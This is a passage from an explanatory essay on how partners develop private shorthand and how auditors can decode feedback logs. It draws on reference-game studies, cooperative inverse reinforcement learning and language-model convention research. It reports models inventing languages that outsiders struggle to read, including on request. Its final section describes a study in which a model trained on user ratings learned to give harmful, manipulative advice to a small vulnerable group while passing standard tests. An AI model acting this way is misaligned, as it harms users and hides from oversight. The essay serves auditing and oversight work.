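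Tests on people gave weaker support. In one experiment, 60 people learned distributions with two peaks, and they got 18% of the concepts right with the teacher network's examples, compared with 8% with random ones. In another, 80 people learned which images belonged to a set, with 76% accuracy from the teacher's examples and 71% from random ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but nobody saw examples from the jointly trained teacher, so the experiments don't measure how badly its code would have confused an outsider. People can also misread a teacher that isn't using a private code. In the first experiment, many seemed to assume that the distribution had one peak, so they took two examples at the peaks to mean that everything in between was likely too.

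### Working towards a goal that only one partner knows

Teachers and learners often have a job to do while the teaching goes on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the human's preferences θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot has to infer it from what the human does, so the human has a reason to act in ways that reveal it.

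Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behaviour, usually assumes that the person is simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this isn't always the human's best choice. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

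Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a plain demonstration would be two staples. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, so that the robot makes 50 of each.

We can see how far this goes by comparing totals. If the human and robot both make some of each, they end up with 51 paperclips and 51 staples, worth 51 whatever θ is. If they both make only staples, they have 92, worth 92(1 − θ). These values are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same reasoning for paperclips, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An outsider who took one of each as a plain demonstration would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5. The mistake is small, and the outsider could avoid it by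 knowing that the human was teaching.

The mistake can be more serious when the human's message is an inaction. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combines this game with the recursive model of teaching. In its simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot initially expects salad, and the human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that treats the human's actions as a plain demonstration doesn't work out the recipe. A robot that expects to be taught infers that the human wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. The human does the same things in both cases, so the results differ only because the robots interpret those actions differently.

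With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated human, the teaching pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a pair that relied on plain demonstration. With a much more erratic human, the rates were 29% and 24%. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a faster way to solve these games, and teaching also emerged in the larger problems this made solvable.

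None of this requires an arbitrary code, but the theory allows one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of strategies as what the human and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Such an advance agreement also makes a coding trick possible. They leave the case of several equally good pairs of strategies to future work. Fisac and colleagues give an example with a red button and a blue button. The human could press the blue button to ask for a blue object and the red button to ask for a red one, but the opposite convention would work just as well if the robot expected it.

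Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the more natural pairing, and an auditor who found only "blue button" in a log would probably guess its meaning correctly for the same reason. The ring is harder to interpret because marking the start of a vacancy is only slightly more natural than marking the end. A phrase like "too thin" may have several natural meanings, and the pair's first few exchanges could determine which one they use.

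### Adaptation without a private code

Two partners can adapt to each other over many lessons without changing what their messages mean. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025) simulates a teacher and groups of students playing a game similar to "Guess Who?". The students have to identify a target from its features, such as whether a character wears a hat. There are 15 yes-or-no features and three types of student, each unable to observe five of the features. The teacher has to find out from the students' responses which features a group can observe.

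The teacher's beliefs about each group carry over from one target to the next, while the students' beliefs about the target reset. The teacher and students never change their rules for choosing what to say or ask. In the version with the most interaction, which Balzan and colleagues call full co-adaptation, the teacher chooses features that the group can probably observe, and students ask questions when the teacher's choices fail.

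The teacher's experience saved about one step per target. A teacher new to the groups needed an average of 10.03 steps before every student had identified the target, and one who had taught 40 targets needed 9.12. The average had already fallen to 8.83 after 20 targets. After 40 targets, groups in which only the students asked questions needed 10.07 steps, and groups that took turns with a teacher who didn't track what the students could observe needed 9.72.

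When students couldn't ask questions, the teacher's adaptation made lessons worse for some of them, which the average result didn't show. As the teacher gained experience, the average share of students who identified the target rose from 81% to 91%, but the number of lessons in which the whole group succeeded fell from 102 to 40 out of 300. The teacher had learned what most of the group could observe and often stopped too early for the rest. After 40 targets, 99% of students of the most common type in each group identified the target, but only 14% of the others did.

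In Balzan and colleagues' model, every message is a true statement about a feature, and its meaning stays fixed however much experience the teacher has. The researchers didn't test whether an outside reader could follow the lessons, but a reader who had the list of possible targets and could observe all 15 features would have at least as much information as any student in the group. The teacher's experience affects which features come up and how soon, but not what anyone can conclude from them. For a private code to form, the learner must also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of message, as the assistant does on the ring.

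## Shorthand between partners and what overhearers understand

People who repeatedly talk about the same things start to develop shorthand within minutes. Psychologists study this with reference games, in which one player describes an item so that another can pick it out of a set. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran such a game with eight pairs of students. The students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a figure built from seven simple shapes, and many of the figures looked vaguely like a person or an animal. One student, the director, told the other, the matcher, how to put the cards in a particular order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they played six rounds with the same figures in different orders.

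One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the description was "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the sixth, and the pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening as joint work. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it, questions it or adds to it. Once both have accepted a description, the director can use a shorter version of it next time. The matcher accepted the director's first attempt without further discussion for 18% of the figures in the first round and 84% in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who had earlier found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

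A matcher could accept a description just by letting the director go on to the next figure. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that people who do this may have misunderstood or may be pretending to understand. The recruiter's silence when she opens the next file is ambiguous in the same way.

The later descriptions also depended less on which cards were left. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words for each successive position, because every card they placed left fewer to confuse with the next. By the sixth round, the drop was only 0.4 words per position. An outsider would need to know which cards remained to follow a first-round description, but knowing what the pair had said in earlier rounds would help more with a sixth-round one.

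Some of this improvement could have come from general practice at the game. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) tested for this by comparing figures that 151 pairs discussed repeatedly with control figures. Accuracy and speed improved more for the repeated figures, so the pairs had learned something specific to those figures. According to the title, their agreements also carried over to objects they had never discussed. If that happens in a workplace, an auditor could find shorthand for something that is never described in full in the log.

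In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) say that a pair has formed an ad hoc convention when they settle on stable expressions that differ from the ones they started with. "Too thin" would qualify if the recruiter used it consistently. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone else can understand the expressions, so it doesn't distinguish a private code from a handy abbreviation.

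### Hearing the words without seeing the figures

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested what happens when a newcomer takes over from an established partner. They put 96 students in groups of three. In each group, a director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with a second, using the same figures. The groups differed in what the second matcher did during the first six rounds.

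| Second matcher during the first game | Time for their own first round | Director's words per figure in that round |
|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director and saw the figures | 70 seconds | 15 |
| Saw and heard everything on a monitor next door | 128 seconds | 23 |
| Heard everything but couldn't see the figures | 217 seconds | 46 |
| Did something unrelated in another room | 196 seconds | 30 |

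For comparison, directors had finished their last round with the first matcher in about 50 seconds, using around ten words per figure.

The second matchers who had heard the whole first game without seeing the figures were no faster than those who had heard none of it. The 21-second difference could easily have been chance, but directors used significantly more words with the ones who had listened. An auditor whose log contains the recruiter's comments but not the applications she was looking at is in a similar position, and could read "like the Leeds batch" many times without learning what that batch was like.

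These results don't measure understanding alone, because the director knew where the second matcher had been and could have explained more than necessary. The students at the monitor had seen and heard the same things as those beside the director, yet they took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers are less confident about what they share with someone who has only watched. Each condition also had only eight groups, and the researchers ran the monitor condition at a different university.

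Newcomers caught up quickly once they could ask questions. Even those who had only listened took 106 seconds in their second round and 49 in their sixth, about the same times as the first matcher. An auditor who can interview the recruiter may therefore learn her shorthand much faster than one who has only the log, provided the recruiter still remembers what she meant.

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested how well outsiders understand a conversation by having overhearers match the figures using words meant for someone else. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) summarises this and similar studies. Overhearers did worse than the original matchers but far better than chance, and those who heard the whole game did better than those who started in the third round.

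The collaborative theory can explain both results. A matcher who doesn't understand can say so, and the director has to try again until the matcher is satisfied. An overhearer gets only the explanation that satisfied someone else, so hearing everything doesn't fully make up for being unable to ask. Someone who joins in the third round has also missed most of the explaining. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment, the first two of the six rounds with the first matcher took about two-thirds of the total time.

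The recruiter's auditor, whose log lacks her full January explanations, is like an overhearer who joined late.

### How much a stranger can still read

Conventions can be specific to a pair without being hard for others to understand. If two partners call a figure "the ice skater", someone who has never played the game might call it a dancer but could still pick it out from the partners' description. Boyce and colleagues tested this with transcripts from online games in which groups of two to six people described 12 tangrams to one another over six rounds.

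In one experiment, 60 people who hadn't played in those games each read 60 short transcripts of a player's description of one figure, from either the first or the last round. The readers chose the right figure 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. They did slightly worse on last-round descriptions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Some figures were much easier to recognise from their descriptions than others.

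A follow-up used games with more extreme differences in how freely people could communicate. Last-round descriptions were somewhat harder to understand than first-round ones, but the difference was smaller when the matchers could reply only with four emoji. In the first experiment, outsiders found later descriptions from six-player games easier to understand than those from two-player games. Boyce and colleagues suggest that small groups with rich communication are freer to move away from ordinary descriptions. If so, a pair like the recruiter and her assistant, who can write whatever they like, is the kind of group most likely to become hard to follow.

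Outsiders were much more likely to understand a description that resembled what other groups had said, especially in the last round. The number of words made little difference. Boyce and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation. An auditor might understand "too thin" more easily than "like the Leeds batch", which is longer but depends on something the pair had seen together.

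For their last experiment, Boyce and colleagues chose ten games with especially idiosyncratic descriptions. Each of 196 new readers saw all 72 transcripts from one game, either in the original order or shuffled. Reading them in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and having played in the original game multiplied those odds by another 4.35. A reader who was right half the time with shuffled transcripts would be right about 69% of the time with ordered ones, and an original player would be right about 91% of the time. The original players may also have tried harder, so taking part may not explain all of their advantage over readers who saw the transcripts in order.

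Keeping a log in order therefore helps outsiders understand some of what they would otherwise miss. The effect was weaker for later rounds, perhaps because by then even readers who saw the descriptions in shuffled order had seen others from the same game.

But the readers in these experiments could see all 12 figures, knew that one of them was the right answer, and found out after every guess whether they were correct. The recruiter's auditor has no list of the rules the recruiter might have meant and nobody to say whether a guess is right. Tangrams also look like familiar things, which helps an outsider work out which figure "ice skater" refers to. An arbitrary choice, such as whether to mark the start or the end of a vacancy, gives an outsider no such clue.

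"Too thin" falls somewhere in between. Its ordinary meaning rules out many possibilities, such as a complaint that the applicant lives too far away, but it could still refer to a rule against gaps between jobs. Most shorthand probably keeps enough ordinary meaning for an outsider to get the gist, and Boyce and colleagues' results are good evidence for that. But an auditor deciding whether a particular rule was discriminatory needs a more precise understanding.

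Boyce and colleagues also tested CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions. It chose the right figure 31% of the time by itself, and 55% after the researchers trained a small network to interpret its output. CLIP processed each description without access to the rest of the game. Current models would presumably do better.

### From one partner to a group

People seem to know that others may not understand their shorthand. When speakers in reference games get a new partner, they usually go back to longer descriptions. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, ask when a speaker would be justified in reusing a convention from one partnership with someone new. In their model, people hold general beliefs about what words mean and adjust them for each partner. They update both the general beliefs and the adjustments as they talk, so they can come to treat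 a meaning that recurs with several partners as general usage.

Suppose a new assistant sees one recruiter call a short CV "too thin". The assistant considers it equally likely that everyone at the firm uses the phrase the same way or that each recruiter has picked one of four meanings at random.

| Recruiters who have used it for a short CV | Chance that everyone at the firm does | Chance that the next recruiter does |
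|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 3 | 94% | 96% |

An auditor can't tell from the first recruiter's usage whether the meaning is her own or the firm's, because it fits both equally well. The second recruiter's usage is much more informative, since two people choosing independently would agree only a quarter of the time. An auditor may therefore learn more about whether a recruiter's usage is shared from a few clear comments by her colleagues than from many months of her own.

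A convention can also spread through one group and remain unfamiliar to others. Boyce and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Robert Hawkins and others, which found that speakers expect new conventions to carry over to members of the same social group but not to outsiders. If every recruiter at the firm used "too thin" for gaps between jobs, the phrase would no longer be private to one recruiter and her assistant, but it would be no clearer to an external auditor.

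Drawings depend on shared history too. In a 2023 experiment on pictorial meaning, which Boyce and colleagues also cite, outsiders identified the targets better when the drawings came from a single game than when they were mixed from ten games. The study's title attributes the meaning of such drawings to both their resemblance to the object and the history of the interaction. A drawing can lose much of its detail and still be recognizable to someone who remembers the earlier versions.

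### Whether language models form shorthand

By 2024, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi were using reference games to study whether language models that can process images form conventions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trains models to do so and includes a text-only version of the game. The speaker has to describe one of four related words without using the word itself. For "dustpan", for example, the speaker could mention the flat thing with a handle that you sweep into, but couldn't say "the pan". The same words come up repeatedly, so the researchers can see whether the descriptions get shorter and the listener gets better at guessing, as happens when people play.

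Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, train models on simulated games between a speaker and a listener. The speaker chooses a description u with probability

S(u | C, T, c),

where C is the set of images, T is the record of earlier trials and c is the image it has to describe. The listener then picks an image l with probability

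L(l | C, T, u).

Both players see T, which contains every earlier target, description and guess. They succeed if l equals c. Their score therefore measures how well a description works for a partner who knows the history, and a pair could score perfectly with descriptions that nobody could understand without T.

According to Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, training has to account for both whether the listener succeeds and how much effort the message takes. These two pressures produce conventions in the models. In the earlier example, the recruiter is the one who saves effort by typing less. The assistant only needs to learn what her short messages mean, so a pair could develop shorthand even if the assistant always writes in full sentences.

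Carmeli and colleagues tested outsiders. They gave models ten images and told them to invent a concise language for describing them. The models were GPT-4o and three others from 2024 and 2025, all much weaker than current ones. Some of GPT-4o's words for flags were fairly easy to guess, such as "Lionblade" for a lion holding a sword and "Twinstar" for two stars. For images of simple solid objects, it invented "snarp", which meant a "zorp" (a matte cylinder) close to a "plok" (a small cube).

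The researchers compared a GPT-4o listener who knew that the speaker was using an invented language with one who didn't. The unaware listener's accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the solid objects. Both listeners read messages of the same length, so length doesn't explain these gaps. One likely reason the gap was smaller on flags is that flag words such as "Twinstar" kept more of their ordinary meaning than "snarp" did.

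Fifteen people also tried to match GPT-4o's descriptions to flags, without knowing its invented language.

| Reader | Five words of ordinary English | One word from the invented language |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Average of the four models | 80% | 47% |

Guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The fall from 85% to 43% overstates the harm the invented words did, because people also had four fewer words to go on. But that doesn't explain the gap between people and GPT-4o, since both saw the same single words. GPT-4o may have been better at the task generally, or may have found it easier to interpret words that another copy of itself had invented. When the researchers asked models to make their messages hard for outsiders to understand, pairs of the same model likewise tended to do better than mixed pairs if each had to work out its own version of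 the language.

This suggests that a model of the same kind as the assistant might interpret the log for an auditor better than a person could. But it might also misread the recruiter's phrases in the same way the assistant did, so agreement between the two models would be weak evidence of what she meant.

The models in this experiment were told to invent their languages before the game began, so the results don't show how quickly a code would develop through use. When they described images in ordinary English, they rarely went beyond words that anyone could look up unless they were limited to a single word, and one of the four never made up a word even then.

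A model's partner may also affect how readable its conventions are. Carmeli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tom Kouwenhoven and others, who compared pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs. All three developed shared vocabularies, and those of mixed pairs were closer to human ones than those of two models. This is mildly reassuring about the recruiter and her assistant, although a vocabulary that works well for one person can still confuse others.

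## What an auditor can recover from a feedback record

An auditor who can't question the recruiter has to rely on what the firm kept. The recruiter's messages alone may have several possible readings, and anything else in the log may rule some of them out. In the four-shift warehouse, one recruiter marks the shift a vacancy starts with and another marks the shift it ends with. This case is simple enough for us to work out how much each additional record would help the auditor.

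### What each kind of log reveals

If the log contains only messages, an auditor can't tell whether "item 2, yes" means evening and night, {2,3}, or afternoon and evening, {1,2}, no matter how long the log is.

The log may also record which vacancy the assistant advertised after each message. If "item 2, yes" led to an advert for {2,3}, the assistant took the marked shift to be the first one, but the recruiter may have meant something else. If she didn't object, the assistant probably understood her, though she may never have looked at the advert.

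A known outcome can settle what the recruiter meant. Suppose the auditor finds a job description that the recruiter wrote herself for one of these vacancies, and it lists evenings and nights. She was therefore marking the start, and the auditor can use this one document to decode the whole log, as long as the recruiter never changed her habit. If the assistant advertised the same job as afternoons and evenings, the auditor can also tell that it misunderstood her.

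| What the firm kept | What the auditor can work out |
|---|---|
| Messages only | Two possible vacancies for each message |
| Messages and the assistant's adverts | How the assistant interpreted each message |
| Messages and one confirmed vacancy | What the recruiter meant each time, until her convention changes |
| All of these | What she meant and whether the assistant understood |

Conventions change, so a confirmed vacancy is less useful for interpreting messages further from it in the log. Suppose the recruiter has a 1% chance of switching convention between one vacancy and the next. The chance that she is using the confirmed convention n vacancies later is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. This is 91% after ten vacancies, 68% after 50 and 57% after 100. By then, the auditor can learn little more from the document than from the labels.

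A second confirmed vacancy helps detect drift. If two confirmed vacancies 100 apart point to different conventions, the teacher must have switched somewhere between them. If she switched only once, the auditor can find where by confirming the vacancy halfway between them and then repeatedly halving the part that contains the switch. This takes at most seven more confirmed vacancies. If the original two agree, the teacher may still have switched and switched back.

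An auditor can learn less from one outcome about "too thin", because the phrase has more than two possible meanings. The auditor would do best to look for applications where those meanings give different results. If the recruiter used the phrase for someone with a long CV and years of supervisory experience but a gap between jobs, only the rule against gaps would fit, out of the three. A hundred applicants with short CVs, little experience and gaps would be consistent with all three rules.

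An auditor also needs to know who sent each message, because a document used to decode one recruiter's log may give the wrong meaning for a colleague's. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models tuned to individual users, notes that most early feedback datasets, and some later collections of conversations, have no stable user identifiers or detailed context about users.

### Records that look clear but mislead

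On the ring, an auditor who relies only on the labels is left with two vacancies and knows it. An auditor who assumes that the recruiter marks the start, when she marks the end, gets every vacancy wrong. The resulting list of jobs is still complete and plausible, so this auditor has no obvious reason to look for a job description.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a similar choice for a robot that learns from demonstrations. In their example, the robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and must learn whether walking on grass is too. A "literal" person simply walks to the goal, so if both are allowed, she is equally likely to use either. A "pedagogic" person always walks on the grass if it is allowed, because she wants to teach the robot.

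Suppose the robot initially thinks grass is as likely to be allowed as not, and then sees her walk on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it now puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it concludes that grass is forbidden, because otherwise she would have used it. The literal assumption leaves the robot less certain than it could be if she is teaching, and the pedagogic assumption may make it certain of something false if she is just walking.

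Milli and Dragan prove that the second mismatch is never better than the first. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ a robot that responds in the best way to her. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ a robot that responds in the best way to H₁. If U is how well a person and robot do together, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person does, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

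They also tested the two assumptions on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and others. People moved through a grid towards a goal, and each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Half were told only to earn points for themselves. The other half knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. Even with people who were teaching, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, but that difference could have been due to chance.

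One reason may be that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the pedagogic model describes. That model fit only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations where the other 30% behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

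Milli and Dragan show that using a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can make a reader worse at working out what those people meant. Their proof uses nine messages with known meanings, each either A or B.

| Message | Times it meant A | Times it meant B | Model 1's chance of it, given A or B | Model 2's chance of it, given A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2/3 or 0 | 2/3 or 0 |
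| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1/3 or 1/3 | 1/3 or 2/3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 or 2/3 | 0 or 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the messages better, giving the nine together four times the probability that Model 2 does. But both models identify the meanings of x₁ and x₃ perfectly, so only x₂ affects how well they recover the meanings. Given x₂, A and B are equally likely under Model 1, so the three true meanings have a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. Under Model 2, B is twice as likely as A, so the joint probability is (1/3)(2/3)², or 0.148. (The printed proof has an exponent of 3 instead of 2, which would reverse the result.) An auditor who chose between two models of the recruiter's habits by how well they predicted her wording could therefore choose the one that is worse at recovering her meanings.

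These results support reading a log literally when the auditor doesn't know how the recruiter chose her messages. But the proof covers only a literal reader whom the teacher had in mind, and the recruiter was adapting to her assistant, not to an auditor. In the earlier regression example, the teacher exaggerated a slope because her learner would shrink it. An outsider who took her numbers at face value would overestimate the slope.

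*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows what a learner gains and loses by treating every choice its teacher makes as deliberate. At each step, the teacher picks one example from a small batch. The learner looks for a lesson that would make the example's label likely and would also lead a helpful teacher to pick that example over the rest of the batch. In simulations with batches of 20, this learner did much better than an ordinary one, even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had passed over. It also did better with human teachers, who chose the most helpful of ten arrows on a small map.

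The advantage disappeared when the examples came from a teacher who chose at random. Yuan and colleagues think the learner was probably over-interpreting choices that meant nothing. It could still learn from a teacher who always picked the least helpful example if it knew the teacher was doing this. Its learning suffered when it was wrong about how the teacher chose. An auditor can make the same mistake with a recruiter who comments on whichever application is at the top of her screen. To check, the auditor would need a record of the applications the recruiter could have commented on but didn't.

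### What the teacher thought she was judging

A record can also mislead because the teacher was mistaken about what the learner had done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and evaluators watching a video thought it was holding the ball. An accurate log would pair their praise with an empty hand. Lang and Forré propose attributing the praise to the successful grasp the evaluators believed had happened.

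In their model, a person values behaviour by its features. If R(ω) is how much the person likes feature ω, then

true value = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω)

feedback = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω)

where λ(ω) is how far the feature was really present and ε(ω) is how far the person believed it was. Someone who knows ε can use the feedback to work out R, and then use R and λ to work out what the behaviour was really worth to the person.

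This doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose the recruiter scores applicants by adding up what supervisory experience and a forklift licence are worth to her. If she believes every applicant she scores has both, and gives every applicant a 3, the two values could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or any other pair that adds up to 3. One score for an applicant she believes has only the licence would determine both values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features the person believed they saw are varied enough to span all those that can occur.

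Their theoretical work starts by assuming that we know which features the person cares about and what the person believed each time, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They show that a less exact model of the person's beliefs can be enough if it can represent the true one, and suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model. To model the recruiter's beliefs even roughly, the auditor would need a record of what was on the recruiter's screen, which may have been only a summary of each application.

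### Testing whether outsiders can read a log

An auditor can test a feedback log by checking how well someone other than the original learner could learn from it. The tests below adapt methods that researchers developed for other purposes, so it is an inference that they apply to feedback logs.

An auditor can train a fresh learner on the log and test whether it handles new cases as well as the original assistant. On the ring, a learner given only the messages will be right half the time, while one also given a single confirmed vacancy can be right every time. The second result shows only that someone with the key can read the log. A better measure is how many confirmed cases the fresh learner needs to match the assistant, compared with how many it needs when the log is in plain language.

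Another test is to use one pair's convention to decode a different pair's log. The decoder will get every vacancy right if both recruiters mark the start, but every one wrong if they use opposite conventions, which is worse than the 50% it would score by relying on the labels. A score below that baseline is a good sign that a log reads naturally but means something else. The auditor has to look at each pair separately, because in a firm where half the recruiters mark the start and half mark the end, the average score would be about 50%, as if the messages were merely vague.

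Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to put such results in bits. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability. By that measure, an intercepted message in a breakable cipher tells us as much as the decrypted text, even if nobody can break the cipher in practice. Xu and colleagues instead start with a set V of the prediction rules that a particular reader can use. If X is the record and Y is the lesson, the reader's remaining uncertainty is

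H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

Here f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to the true lesson y after seeing the record x, E is the average over cases, and "inf" picks out the lowest average that any rule in V can achieve. The usable information is how much the record reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the reader has no record. The definition requires that the reader always be able to ignore the record. On the ring, with four equally common vacancies and a recruiter who marks the start, it gives these results.

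| What the reader can do, besides ignoring the message | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Rely on the label alone | 1 bit |
| Assume that she marks the start, or that she marks the end | 2 bits |
| Assume only that she marks the end | 0 bits |

The reader who can use either convention gets the full 2 bits because the definition uses whichever rule works best on cases with known answers, which in effect reveals the right convention. The reader who can use only the wrong convention gets 0 bits because the definition lets that reader ignore the messages. A real auditor who didn't know the convention was wrong would use it and get every vacancy wrong. The auditor should therefore also choose a way of reading the log in advance and report how often it fails.

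Usable information is easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information when records are complicated. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that typically shrinks as the square root of the number of known cases grows, so halving the bound takes about four times as many cases. A reader with a richer set of rules needs more cases. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restates the measure and includes a version for the information one source adds to another. An auditor could use this version to estimate how much the assistant's behaviour adds to the recruiter's messages, and so whether that behaviour is worth storing.

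Good results on all these tests wouldn't prove that a log is complete or honest, because people who wanted to conceal something could plan for the tests.

### Tools for explaining preference data

Researchers have built tools that summarise large collections of feedback in plain language. Most of these tools analyse preference data, where a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one.

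In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) look for a short list of principles that would reproduce people's choices. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well these account for the data and discards those that do badly. The researchers judge the list by agreement, the percentage of the original choices that a language model reproduces when it follows the list. One intended use is to find undesirable biases among the people giving feedback.

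High agreement doesn't guarantee that a principle is the one people had in mind. If every applicant the recruiter called "too thin" had a short CV, little experience and a gap between jobs, a principle based on any one of these would reproduce her choices perfectly.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin with the responses instead of the choices. They convert each response into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then subtract one list from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, represents each difference using only about four of 32 features. A language model gives each feature a description, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

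Across seven datasets, a much less transparent model predicted people's choices better than chance, and these features achieved an average of 67% of that improvement. In one dataset, annotators had written down their reasons, which the method did not use. For 60.4% of the pairs, at least one active feature matched the written reason, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method can find serious problems. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often chose unsafe answers instead. Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in up to 1,000 of the strongest examples before training a model to rate responses. A model trained on the original choices scored 8.9% on a safety test, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 choices were reversed, a model trained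 on the new data scored 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

Another of their findings shows how a clear description can mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The annotators seem to have been rejecting irrelevant answers. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the questions people had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

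Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If the responses in each pair never differ in some respect, people's choices between them can't reveal a preference about it. Suppose the assistant never offered the recruiter two orderings that differed only in how they treated gaps between jobs. A tool might then find no preference about gaps, even if she had one.

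Both tools would probably miss much of a private code. The feature-based method works from a prompt, two responses and a choice, so a phrase that got its meaning three months earlier would look the same as one used for the first time. Pooling data from people with opposite habits can also hide a strong signal. Movva and colleagues partly address this by estimating separate effects for each annotator where a dataset identifies them. They found that annotators overall strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but about 18% preferred paragraphs. An auditor could adapt this method to estimate separate effects for each month of one recruiter's log, if the log held enough choices.

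### When an assistant treats some users differently

Averages can also hide what an assistant has learned to do with a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model about personal problems, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model could see notes from earlier conversations that hinted at who those users were.

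Even when only 2% of users gave such ratings, the model learned to pick out those users and behaved well with almost everyone else. One comparison used two identical messages in which a man named Mateo wrote that he had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for admitting the problem and offered to help him find its causes. When the notes described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

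The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests don't include the notes that triggered the harmful replies. A random sample of conversations could also miss the problem. If it affects 2% of users, a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including none of them, and an auditor needs to sample 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor would do better to replay the same messages with different users' notes and compare the replies, but can only do this if the firm has kept the notes.

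This differs from a private code because an outsider who sees Mateo's conversation can understand it, though they may misread the rating. A thumbs-up from most users meant that the advice was good, but from a few it meant that the model had told them what they wanted to hear. The users were simulated and the model was a small one from 2024, so the experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is.

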